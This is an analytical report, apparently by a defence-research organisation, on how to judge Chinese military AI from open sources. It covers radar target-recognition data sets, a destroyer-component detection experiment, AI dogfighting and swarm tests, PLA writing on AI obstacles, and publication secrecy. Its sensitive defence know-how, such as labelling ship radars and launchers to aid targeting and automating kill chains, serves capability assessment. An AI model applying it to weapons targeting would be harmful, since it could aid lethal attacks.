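SARATR-X also relied on the background. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in MSTAR images, it still identified 79.2 percent of them correctly, about six points more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya suggests that training on radar images teaches a model the texture of terrain especially well, though he has not tested this. On new terrain, SARATR-X did worse than the other network in Shaya's experiments but better in those of Liu and colleagues, so the ranking probably depends on the details of training.

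NUDT released its next version in July 2026. In *SARATR-X-v2*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) describe training on about 320,000 images from 17 data sets, this time with eight Nvidia A800 data-centre chips. The model scored 98.7 on MSTAR and 98.4 on ATRNet-STAR, and ranked first on ten of twelve tests covering vehicles, ships, aircraft and land cover. Its training data included 68,091 images from ATRNet-STAR, the same number as the random split's training set, which covers all five kinds of terrain. High scores on images like these don't show that the model would work in a place it has never encountered. Li and colleagues say they have not established that it is robust across different sensors and resolutions.

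### What a data set adds to a paper count

A bibliometric study would count ATRNet-STAR as one paper, but it took far more work than one paper normally does. Eight people collected the images over six months, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating them. If they all worked full time, that is more than nine person-years of labour. The team also had to hire vehicles and sites and get permission to fly. CSET's clusters had already pointed to the PLA's interest in target recognition, and work on this scale is stronger evidence of it than another paper on MSTAR would be.

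The data set also shows that a PLA university can commission fine-grained radar images in two bands, from several angles and over real terrain. It could presumably commission similar images of the PLA's own tanks, or of foreign vehicles if it had access to any. Researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the Seven Sons, have imaged eight military vehicles and an aircraft at a national defence park. Liu and colleagues do not list that data set as openly available.

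The ATRNet-STAR paper suggests that China's open research was short of data. Liu and colleagues complain that the public datasets hold fewer than 200,000 usable images, most of them of ships. PLA units may have much better collections that they don't share, so the shortage may not extend to the armed forces. The ATRNet-STAR dataset contains no military vehicles, and anyone can download it, including the American armed forces.

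### Zhousidun

In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a more openly military data set on Roboflow, a website for sharing images to train AI. The data set was called *Zhousidun*, "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the air and missile defence system on American destroyers. It held 608 images, mostly photographs of Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with some of Japanese, South Korean and other allied ships. Someone had drawn boxes around the ships' radars and missile launchers. Gupta, Walker and colleagues identified 48 American destroyers from their hull numbers in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024).

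Gupta and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on detecting ships and related subjects, and found that researchers almost always label the whole ship rather than its parts. They suggest that labeling the parts could help a small drone or precision weapon aim at a ship's radar, or help software tell destroyers from other ships by looking for equipment that only destroyers carry.

To see how useful the images were, they trained YOLOv8, a widely used public detection program, on 557 of them and tested it on the other 51. YOLOv8 scored 0.926 on mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a program finds most of the objects and marks few wrong places. They consider this score good for many targeting tasks.

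Gupta and colleagues then built a computer model of a destroyer at sea and tested the program on pictures of it from many directions. The score fell to 0.45. The program found only 26 percent of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of the places it marked were right. It scored 0.34 and found 18 percent in pictures from steep angles like a satellite's. They conclude that no military is likely to field such a program, but that it would be a good start for a team with better pictures to add.

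They could not establish who made the data set or why. The name of the account that posted it points to ShanghaiTech University, but they write that the maker could have been a university researcher, a navy scientist or a student hoping for a job in the defence industry. They found no link to a PLA unit, contract or weapon. Most of the pictures came from news media, military websites and Google Earth, so the pictures show nothing about the cameras the Chinese navy uses.

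Gupta and colleagues still call the method a potentially useful predictor of China's military AI, reasoning that armed forces use much the same public programs as everyone else. But they also argue that data are now the main difference between militaries' models, which weakens their case. If they are right, an analyst can learn little from a program trained on 557 pictures from the internet about one trained on the Chinese navy's own photographs. The experiment is better evidence of what an outsider can build with public material, in this case a rough detector that works from some angles.

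### Rare targets

The Berkeley test had another limit common in this research. Every picture contained a destroyer, so the test could not show how often the program would mistake a merchant ship or an empty stretch of sea for one. Warships are rare at sea, so false alarms matter much more there than in a laboratory.

Suppose a radar satellite picks up 10,000 ships and other objects, and ten of them are warships. A program detects 99 percent of warships and wrongly reports 1 percent of everything else. It will report about 10 warships correctly, and it will also report about 100 of the other 9,990 objects. Only about 9 percent of its reports are right. In general,

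share of reports that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of objects that are warships.

If researchers test the same program on 1,000 warships and 1,000 other ships, it correctly reports 990 warships and wrongly reports 10 other ships as warships, so 99 percent of its reports are right. That share is higher than at sea only because the mix of ships is different. For even half its reports to be right at sea, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

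A program can be useful even if only 9 percent of its reports are right. It reduces 10,000 objects to about 110, which a few analysts can check by eye. A second sensor could also examine those 110. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first sensor's, about 91 percent of the remaining reports would be right. In practice the mistakes are often related, because a freighter that looks like a warship to one radar may look like one to the next. A missile that chooses its own target has no analyst to check it, so it needs a far lower false-alarm rate.

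### Questions to ask of a recognition paper

- Whose data did the researchers use? A score on MSTAR reveals nothing about the team's own sensors. If the team collected its own images, the analyst should look at which vehicles or ships it chose, who paid and who flew the aircraft.
- Which sensor took the images? ATRNet-STAR's radar flew a few hundred metres above the ground and resolved details of 12 to 15 centimetres. Liu and colleagues write that satellite sets are usually coarser than one metre, which makes vehicles hard to find in them, so a result from a drone may not carry over to a satellite.
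- Where did they test the model? The most informative papers report accuracy on new terrain and at new angles, and count false alarms in scenes without targets. Shaya recommends that researchers also publish scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone, which takes two extra training runs.
- What hardware does it run on? Papers often name the cards that trained the model, but a drone or missile has to run it on a small computer with little power. Gupta and colleagues chose YOLOv8 for this reason, although newer designs beat it by at least 17 percent on most standard tests. An analyst should look for the time the model takes per image on a device that would fit in the weapon.
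- What countermeasures did it face? The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR stood still, at set distances from one another, in dry weather with light wind. Trees and buildings hid some of them, but the collection did not vary camouflage, decoys or jamming, and an opponent in a war would use all three.

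## What autonomy papers and military journals show

Recognition software only identifies what a sensor has already recorded, but an autonomous aircraft also has to act, and every turn it makes changes what its sensors pick up next. Researchers therefore have to test it in simulated or real flight instead of on a fixed set of images like MSTAR. An analyst can learn more from how realistic the flight was than from the score.

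### A ladder of evidence

Analysts can rank autonomy research by the hardest conditions in which anyone tested the system:

1. **Simulation.** The aircraft and its opponent exist only in software. Researchers can run thousands of fights cheaply, and the program can receive the opponent's exact position.
2. **Indoor flight.** A real drone flies in a hall, with no wind and steady light. Cameras on the walls often tell it where it is.
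3. **Outdoor flight.** The aircraft has to cope with wind, glare, obstacles and its own sensor errors, using a computer small enough to carry.
4. **Flight under jamming.** An opponent, or a test team playing one, blocks radio links and satellite navigation. Autonomy is worth most to an armed force here, because a remotely piloted drone loses its pilot when the link fails.
5. **Use by troops.** Military units operate the system without its developers, in exercises or in war.

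Most published work on air combat is on the first rung. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) describes a typical system for an armed drone. A neural network chooses from a library of eight basic manoeuvres, and a control program works the drone's control surfaces to fly the one chosen. Deep reinforcement learning trains the network over many simulated duels, awarding points for good outcomes and adjusting the network to score higher.

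For each situation s and manoeuvre a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total points it can expect if it chooses that manoeuvre. In the standard form of the method, called a double deep Q-network, a training program moves this estimate after each choice toward

r + γQ′(s′, a*),

where r is the points just earned, s′ is the new situation, a* is the manoeuvre the network now rates highest, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Q′ is a second, older copy of the network. Because one copy picks the manoeuvre and the other values it, the system is less likely to overrate a manoeuvre that once did well by luck.

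In Lv's paper, a drone won 85.75 percent of its simulated fights against a scripted opponent, a figure that depends on how good the script was. Lv works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, so the paper meets the affiliation test for a military link, but it shows only that the method works in simulation. A stronger simulated result comes from *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), in which a program beat human players more than 75 percent of the time.

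Headlines often omit the stage of testing a system has reached. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) covers a Chinese program that uses the movement of a jet's control surfaces to predict where it will go. The tests it describes, including one against an F-15 that dropped its weapons and climbed sharply, were simulated.

The best-known indoor result comes from civilian research at the University of Zurich, whose drone beat three champion human pilots on a racing track in 2023. Results on the fourth rung are much harder to find in open journals. Many Chinese articles discuss jamming, but they may rest on simulations or survey other people's work, so the analyst has to check whether anyone flew an aircraft while a jammer was on.

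### AI in air combat

The American record begins with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, where a program from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. If the two had been equally good, the program would have won all five about 3 percent of the time, so it was probably the better player of this game. The game also suited the program, which flew very close to its opponent and fired from unusual angles. The Washington Times (2024) reports that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

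The US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In the first half of December 2022, AI programs flew it 12 times against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Some of these engagements were dogfights and others took place beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

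That September the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to a test pilot school officer in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). In more demanding tests in April 2026, the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to find its targets and made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The target aircraft was a T-38 training jet, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch.

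The Chinese record also begins in simulators. In June 2021 *PLA Daily* reported that an air force brigade was training against an AI opponent. According to Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had won an air combat contest, could beat it at first. The program learned from each session and later beat the pilots, according to The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*. Of China's air-combat AI systems, this one has the clearest evidence of use by troops, but it is a training aid.

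In February 2023 a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute in Sichuan, reported a flight test in a Chinese aeronautics journal. Two small fixed-wing drones fought each other, one flown by a program on an onboard computer and the other by a person on the ground using remote control. The human attacked first, then dived to lure the program's drone into the ground and tried to make it overshoot by slowing suddenly. The team stopped after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't shake it off, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*.

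| Date of test | Country | What the AI flew | Opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | United States | Simulated F-16 | F-16 pilot in a simulator | AI won 5–0 |
| By June 2021 | China | Simulated fighter | Air force pilots in a simulator | AI lost at first, later won |
| Before October 2022 | China | Small drone | Small drone flown from the ground | AI ahead after about 90 seconds |
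| December 2022 | United States | X-62A | Computer-generated aircraft | Number of flights |
| September 2023 | United States | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Closest distance and speed, no winner |
| April 2026 | United States | X-62A with infrared sensor | T-38 | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

Judged only by dates, China would appear to be ahead. According to the journal's page for Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning*, the editors received the manuscript on 8 October 2022. The Chinese flight therefore took place at least eleven months before an AI-flown X-62A met a crewed aircraft, and about two months before the X-62A's first AI dogfights against computer-generated opponents.

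The test conditions make the Chinese result less impressive. The Chinese drones were small and cheap enough to lose, while the X-62A is a full-size fighter that carries people. A person steering a drone from the ground probably sees less of the fight than a pilot in a cockpit. One win is also weak evidence, since an evenly matched program would win a single fight half the time. The Chinese team designed its decision software to be independent of the aircraft's hardware, so the PLA could install it in many types of aircraft. The test doesn't show that the software could control a fighter, which flies much faster and behaves differently near its limits.

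The Chinese team's program made 1,000 decisions a second on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer, but the researchers listed limited onboard computing as a remaining problem that can badly weaken such a pilot. They still had to train the program on a large computer on the ground. The work appears to have continued with drones, as two members of the 2023 team also worked on *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team may have moved on to larger aircraft without publishing the work, but the open papers contain no evidence of this. The 2026 paper names a lack of confidence in "black box" neural networks as the main obstacle to practical use. The DARPA manager who ran the F-16 programme until July 2026 raised a similar concern, saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat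 AI.

The Chinese team reported who won but not the date of the flight. The Americans published the month, speed and distance, but neither DARPA nor AFRL said whether the human or the machine won. The missing result may matter less than it seems, because the test team was building up cautiously to close passes, and Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, presents them mainly as proof of safety. Neither country has published a win rate over many dogfights between real aircraft, which would be much better evidence of capability.

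The two countries also released their results in different forms. Most of what outsiders know about the X-62A comes from press releases, videos and interviews, which can be slow to appear. DARPA (2024) announced the September 2023 flights in April 2024, and the air force made the April 2026 intercepts public in August. A corpus of journal papers would contain plenty of Chinese work on AI dogfighting but little about the most advanced American tests. The Chinese researchers read beyond the journals, and four of the 32 references in the 2023 paper concern the AlphaDogfight Trials or their parent DARPA programme.

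On the public evidence, the United States has tested AI in air combat under clearly harder conditions than China has, though this comparison covers only tests. Neither country has yet reached combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side, which Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes as the next step for the United States.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one person can direct many of them. Communication becomes harder as the group grows, because ten drones form 45 pairs but 200 drones form 19,900. In a large swarm, every drone can't communicate with every other all the time. Engineers usually let each drone exchange data only with its neighbours, or give it enough autonomy to operate with little data.

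The Chinese result that researchers know best is from a civilian university, Zhejiang, where a group flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest in 2022. Each drone navigated with its own camera and computer and broadcast its planned path to the others to avoid collisions. This was outdoor flight in difficult surroundings, the third rung, but nobody was jamming the radio links or trying to shoot the drones down. The paper has no military author, so the affiliation test would miss it, yet it ranks higher on the ladder than many simulations from PLA universities.

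The American military had flown a larger group six years earlier. In October 2016, three navy fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017 and said the drones made decisions collectively and flew in formation. But they flew in open sky, where finding a path is much easier than among trees.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), cites a Chinese state television programme from January 2026 about swarm tests at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to the programme, one operator can control more than 200 drones, which fly in precise formations and divide up tasks such as watching several targets at once. State media footage from 2025 shows the GJ-11, a military drone, working with a crewed J-20 fighter, and the PLA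 included uncrewed "intelligent" forces in its parade that September.

The size of a drone swarm is, by itself, weak evidence of autonomy. Light-show companies fly thousands of drones along routes computed in advance. To place the NUDT swarm on the ladder, an analyst would need to know whether the drones chose their own routes, what happened when some dropped out, and whether they could continue without satellite navigation or a link to the operator. Television footage rarely shows this. The GJ-11 footage has the same weakness, because two aircraft can look well coordinated whether software or a remote pilot is flying the drone.

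Wang and colleagues also reviewed Chinese articles on swarms. Most covered basic problems, such as planning paths, holding formation and assigning targets. The intended missions varied widely and included defending an area, striking several targets and fighting other swarms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA expects battles between swarms to become normal, but that swarms are still under development. They add that in Ukraine people still fly most drones by hand.

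### What Chinese officers and engineers write about military AI

Chinese officers and engineers also publish articles about what military AI is for and what stands in its way. These articles reveal more about priorities and doubts than technical papers do. Two American studies have analyzed them systematically.

For the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 relevant articles from CNKI, published in 2020–2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest came from other companies, a ministry, or authors with no stated employer.

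Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in the military use of AI. Authors from a laboratory at Tsinghua University wrote that, compared with other military powers, China's military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Their complaints were often specific:

- Data: authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that staff seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and that exercises are too small and mild to stand in for combat.
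- Sensors: an industry official wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones in quality. Others doubted that sensors could reliably tell military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters.
- Communications: several authors feared that jamming would cut the links between drones and ground stations, and that data links were too slow for live video.
- Testing: authors complained of missing standards and high costs, and noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

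Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common pessimism was. Fewer than half of the 130 articles he collected discussed obstacles at all. He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that authors who can't safely criticise the PLA may instead say what it should develop. That is sensible for a country with censorship, but some authors who recommend better data links may want to improve ones that are already good.

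Wang and colleagues covered a later period, January 2024 to July 2025. They reviewed more than 100 items, which were articles from 16 journals and news and commentary from outlets such as *PLA Daily*. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, and others are AI or defence-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish. When a journal's full text was not available online, the team used abstracts or summaries.

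The main theme was speed in targeting. A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it, and the articles proposed using AI for nearly all of them: detecting objects, classifying them, tracking them, guiding missiles, guessing an opponent's intentions and advising commanders. *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on the subject. Two authors from an air defence brigade proposed in one article that commanders issue a live list of targets and let software assign each one to the most suitable weapon, much as a delivery app assigns orders to drivers. Logistics was the second theme, with articles on automated warehouses and on predicting when equipment will fail.

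Chinese authors worried about scarce data, especially for underwater sensing and complex air combat, and about officers who don't understand AI well enough to question its advice. One article in *PLA Daily* compared AI to a violin and argued that the player's skill matters more than the instrument. Others feared that an enemy could feed false signals to Chinese AI, or that commanders would consider only the options a program offered.

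Wang and colleagues found very little on escalation, on AI that escapes human control, or on AI helping more countries and groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. They offer several explanations, including a lack of interest, secrecy, and a belief that such questions belong to civilian experts.

Bresnick's study and the one by Wang and colleagues probably differ on escalation more because of their sources than because Chinese military thinking changed after 2022. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought that AI could make war between major powers more likely, but six of the seven keyword pairs in the search combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which is the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. A search like that mainly finds people who already write about escalation. Wang and colleagues drew mostly on engineering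 journals, where the subject seldom comes up.

Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what the PLA does in practice, and their comparison with news reports supports this. They found news reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many reports on AI in training. The journals focus on faster decisions in combat and groups of cooperating machines, but for these uses Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications and no evidence of use. They leave open how often ideas from the journals reach deployment, and whether the journals give reliable early warning of what the PLA will field.

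### How much weight to give self-criticism

Some of the criticism is probably candid. The critics write in Chinese for other specialists, and Bresnick thinks it unlikely that they would deliberately mislead that audience. The Dalian complaint about paper records is convincing because it is specific, embarrassing to the navy and of little use as propaganda. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, and censors can remove an article, so the published complaints may be milder than the private ones.

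Other criticism may be meant to win funding. The official who called Chinese sensors inferior is vice chairman of the industry's alliance, and in the same article he asked the government to fund sensor companies. He may well be right, but he would have reason to say so even if he were wrong. Armed forces and their suppliers everywhere gain from describing a rival as ahead. Bresnick notes that American experts increasingly worry that China has overtaken the United States in military AI, while Chinese experts worry that the United States is ahead. They can't both be right about who leads overall, so a claim that one's own side is behind is weak evidence that it is.

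A third kind repeats official language. The PLA's leaders have long criticised their officers for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently. An author who writes that officers lack the skills to use AI is partly applying an approved criticism to a new subject. Admitting that AI has risks is not a sign of dissent either. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, and found warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation.

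Authors may also not know how capable the PLA really is. Many of those in Bresnick's study work outside the PLA, and even PLA authors may be unaware of its latest systems or forbidden to mention them. Their judgements are also old, since the articles date from 2020–2022, before language models came into wide use. Nearly all appeared before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

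The complaint about scarce combat data is the best supported. It appears in both studies, several years apart, from authors in different institutions who don't all stand to gain from the same contract. It also fits what the NUDT team behind ATRNet-STAR wrote about the shortage of radar images, and the easily confirmed fact that China has not fought a major war since 1979. It supports the conclusion that PLA researchers regard the lack of realistic data as a serious obstacle, but it doesn't show that Chinese systems are worse than American ones. Wang and colleagues suggest watching PLA exercises and the fielding of new uncrewed systems, since these produce the data that PLA researchers say they lack.

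## Secrecy, silence and papers meant to be noticed

An article by a PLA officer reaches foreign readers only if the officer chose to write it and a censor let it through. Technical papers pass through similar filters, so the published record reflects people's reasons for publishing as well as the research they do. When a group stops publishing on a subject, or starts to advertise its results, an analyst has to work out why.

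### Reasons to publish and reasons to hide

Scientists need papers to get jobs and promotions, and they want credit for being first. Universities use papers to attract students and foreign partners. Governments gain prestige from them and may want a rival to know about a weapon, since it can't deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. But armed forces worry that an opponent will copy a method or find a way to defeat it, and companies worry about their competitors.

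An armed force can draw attention to a capability and still keep secrets by announcing a test but withholding the details. The United States did this when it announced that the X-62A had flown a dogfight against a crewed F-16 but did not say who won.

*Open Access in China* (McKenna, 2026), an overview for the publisher MDPI, describes official policies that encourage Chinese researchers to make their papers free to read. But officials also worry about what foreigners can learn by combining pieces of public information. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis, published on the website of China's secrecy agency, warning that big data blurs the line between confidential and ordinary information.

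American rules depend more on the stage of the work. Fundamental research normally stays open, while employees of military laboratories generally need clearance before they release technical work. So if American papers become scarce as a technology approaches use, an analyst can't conclude from this that one project is special.

Commercial AI laboratories also withhold technical details. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Some Chinese companies are more open. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the models, and this has won it users around the world. When armed forces buy commercial models, open papers may not describe the most important part of their AI.

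### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

The best-known case of an analyst learning from missing papers concerns nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 article in *Physics Today*, draws on physicists' letters and on interviews to reconstruct how they organised that silence themselves.

In 1935, before anyone had discovered fission, the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard had proposed a pact under which physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy in science.

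German chemists found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable him if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days later and said nothing about secrecy. The French heard no more for weeks, and in March 1939 they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

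Szilard and his friends then persuaded the Columbia group to hold back papers it had already submitted, and won support from a laboratory in Washington and from leading physicists in Britain. Under the agreement, journals would still receive papers, to record who had made a discovery first, but would delay printing them. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but agreed to accept a majority decision.

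Joliot refused in early April. His team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they feared that rivals who published would get the credit and the money for nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken American press report that made their discovery seem already known. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and it may have encouraged Soviet physicists to do the same.

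The second attempt, in 1940, worked. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Louis Turner, at Princeton, delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. In June, however, the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed an article on the first step toward that element by two Berkeley scientists who hadn't seen the connection with bombs.

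Their article brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his new place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the harmless ones and sent the others only to a small circle of scientists. Breit told the authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, without any government involvement, he controlled everything that American scientists published on fission.

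He succeeded largely because German troops were overrunning France at the time. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one editor, John Tate, and that authors no longer had to give up credit for their discoveries. An analyst studying a silence today can likewise ask who could have organised it, how many journals would have had to cooperate, and what the authors received in return.

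The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi was furious at the suggestion that he should hide the result, but Columbia's George Pegram asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later made the same measurement badly, gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. An analyst counting papers would be unlikely to notice one missing measurement.

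### What Flerov worked out

Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while in the Soviet armed forces, he looked through foreign journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it in two years, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

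The library's account says that Stalin promptly started a Soviet programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Moscow also had better evidence by then. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were starting large efforts to build a fission weapon. They credit these reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear scientists. Flerov's conclusion was correct, but the government had probably reached it without him.

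The papers that physicists did publish had also alerted Soviet scientists. In February 1941, V.A. Maslov urged the Soviet defence commissar to organise work on atomic energy for military purposes. He based his case for a chain reaction on recent papers, most of them foreign (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941).

Flerov was unusually well placed to interpret the silence. Physicists in several countries had been publishing eagerly on fission, so he knew what a normal year looked like. Fission had an obvious military use, and the papers stopped in several countries during a war. He was also checking one subject he already had reason to suspect, rather than searching hundreds of subjects for a gap.

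Even so, Flerov could infer effort from the silence, but not progress. German physicists had also stopped publishing, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Flerov learned this in 1945 on a Soviet mission to Germany. American scientists stopped publishing in mid-1940, when the government's uranium committee was nearly inactive, so a reader who noticed the gap that autumn would have inferred a large American bomb project that didn't yet exist.

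Soviet silence after the war would have been much harder to interpret. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, by Bukharin and Karpyuk, describes a decree of June 1947 that made unfinished research in every field secret until the authorities allowed publication. Even research on classical languages needed permission. In July the leadership stopped three foreign-language scientific journals on the grounds that they presented Soviet achievements to foreign intelligence services. Its advisers also accused scientists of valuing foreign recognition too highly. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, complained to Stalin in 1948 that secrecy was harming physics, including research on cosmic rays. A foreign reader who saw Soviet papers disappear could not have picked out the bomb project, because the rules hid harmless work as well.

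### Controls on today's record

CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly publications that appear in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). On 1 April 2023 it stopped many foreign users from downloading theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* cited new rules on sending data abroad. Times Higher Education reported that the order had apparently come from the security services.

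Separately, CNKI removed some journal articles while it checked its copyright permissions. China's market regulator had opened a competition investigation into CNKI in May 2022, which raised questions about copyright. The removed articles don't appear in searches, according to the California Digital Library's notice *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). An analyst would therefore see no sign that anything was missing. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Council on East Asian Libraries, asked CNKI to stop deleting these entries so that researchers could at least learn that a work existed.

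CNKI restored access in stages. East View, which distributes CNKI abroad, reported in *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024) that theses in literature, education and economics reopened for testing in March 2024, before those in engineering, electronics and military affairs. All the theses were back by April, but East View's list of restored material did not include patents. Anyone can search CNKI for free, and visitors to Japan's National Diet Library can read CNKI's journals in every field, according to the library's guide *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方*, updated in September 2026.

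In late 2023, foreign analysts could not read new Chinese theses on radar, although Chinese students may have written as many as before. These restrictions on foreign access are not evidence that PLA authors published less.

China has also tightened its secrecy rules. A revised state secrets law took effect in May 2024 and extended protection to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Brussee reports that China's cabinet told officials in 2022 to prevent leaks from the combination of many harmless pieces of data, and that regulations in 2024 also addressed this risk. Unlabeled information can count as a state secret if it could bear on national security. A cautious editor or university therefore has reason to withhold a paper that no rule clearly forbids, though the effect on military journals is unknown.

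The best measurements concern websites. Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through connections in 14 countries. More than half did not open from abroad, but only about a tenth of all the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Slow networks and poor infrastructure explained most of the other failures. An analyst who took every unreachable site as a sign of secrecy would have been wrong about four in five of them. Some PLA procurement notices have also vanished from the web, so analysts save copies. The United States also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military sites.

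China's newest proposal on export controls may encourage publication, because it exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and asked for comments until 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

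The draft restricts the core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. According to a Chinese magazine article by Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is among the top ten but is exempt because its weights are public. ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it is not exempt. A company that wants foreigners to run its model on their own servers therefore has a reason to publish the weights.

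The government keeps some control over new releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered theirs with the authorities before the final rules took effect, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Scholars and companies may now publish more to keep their work exempt, or officials may press them to hold back work before it becomes exempt. Any effect on journals would appear in 2027 at the earliest, and the analyst would have to compare the years before and after to see whether publication rose or fell.

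### Testing a silence

Suppose a university group has averaged 12 papers a year on finding ships in radar images, and this year it published three. The analyst should first ask how often a drop that large would happen by chance. A Poisson model, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate, gives the probability of three or fewer papers when the average is 12:

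P = e⁻¹² × (1 + 12 + 12²/2 + 12³/6) ≈ 0.0023,

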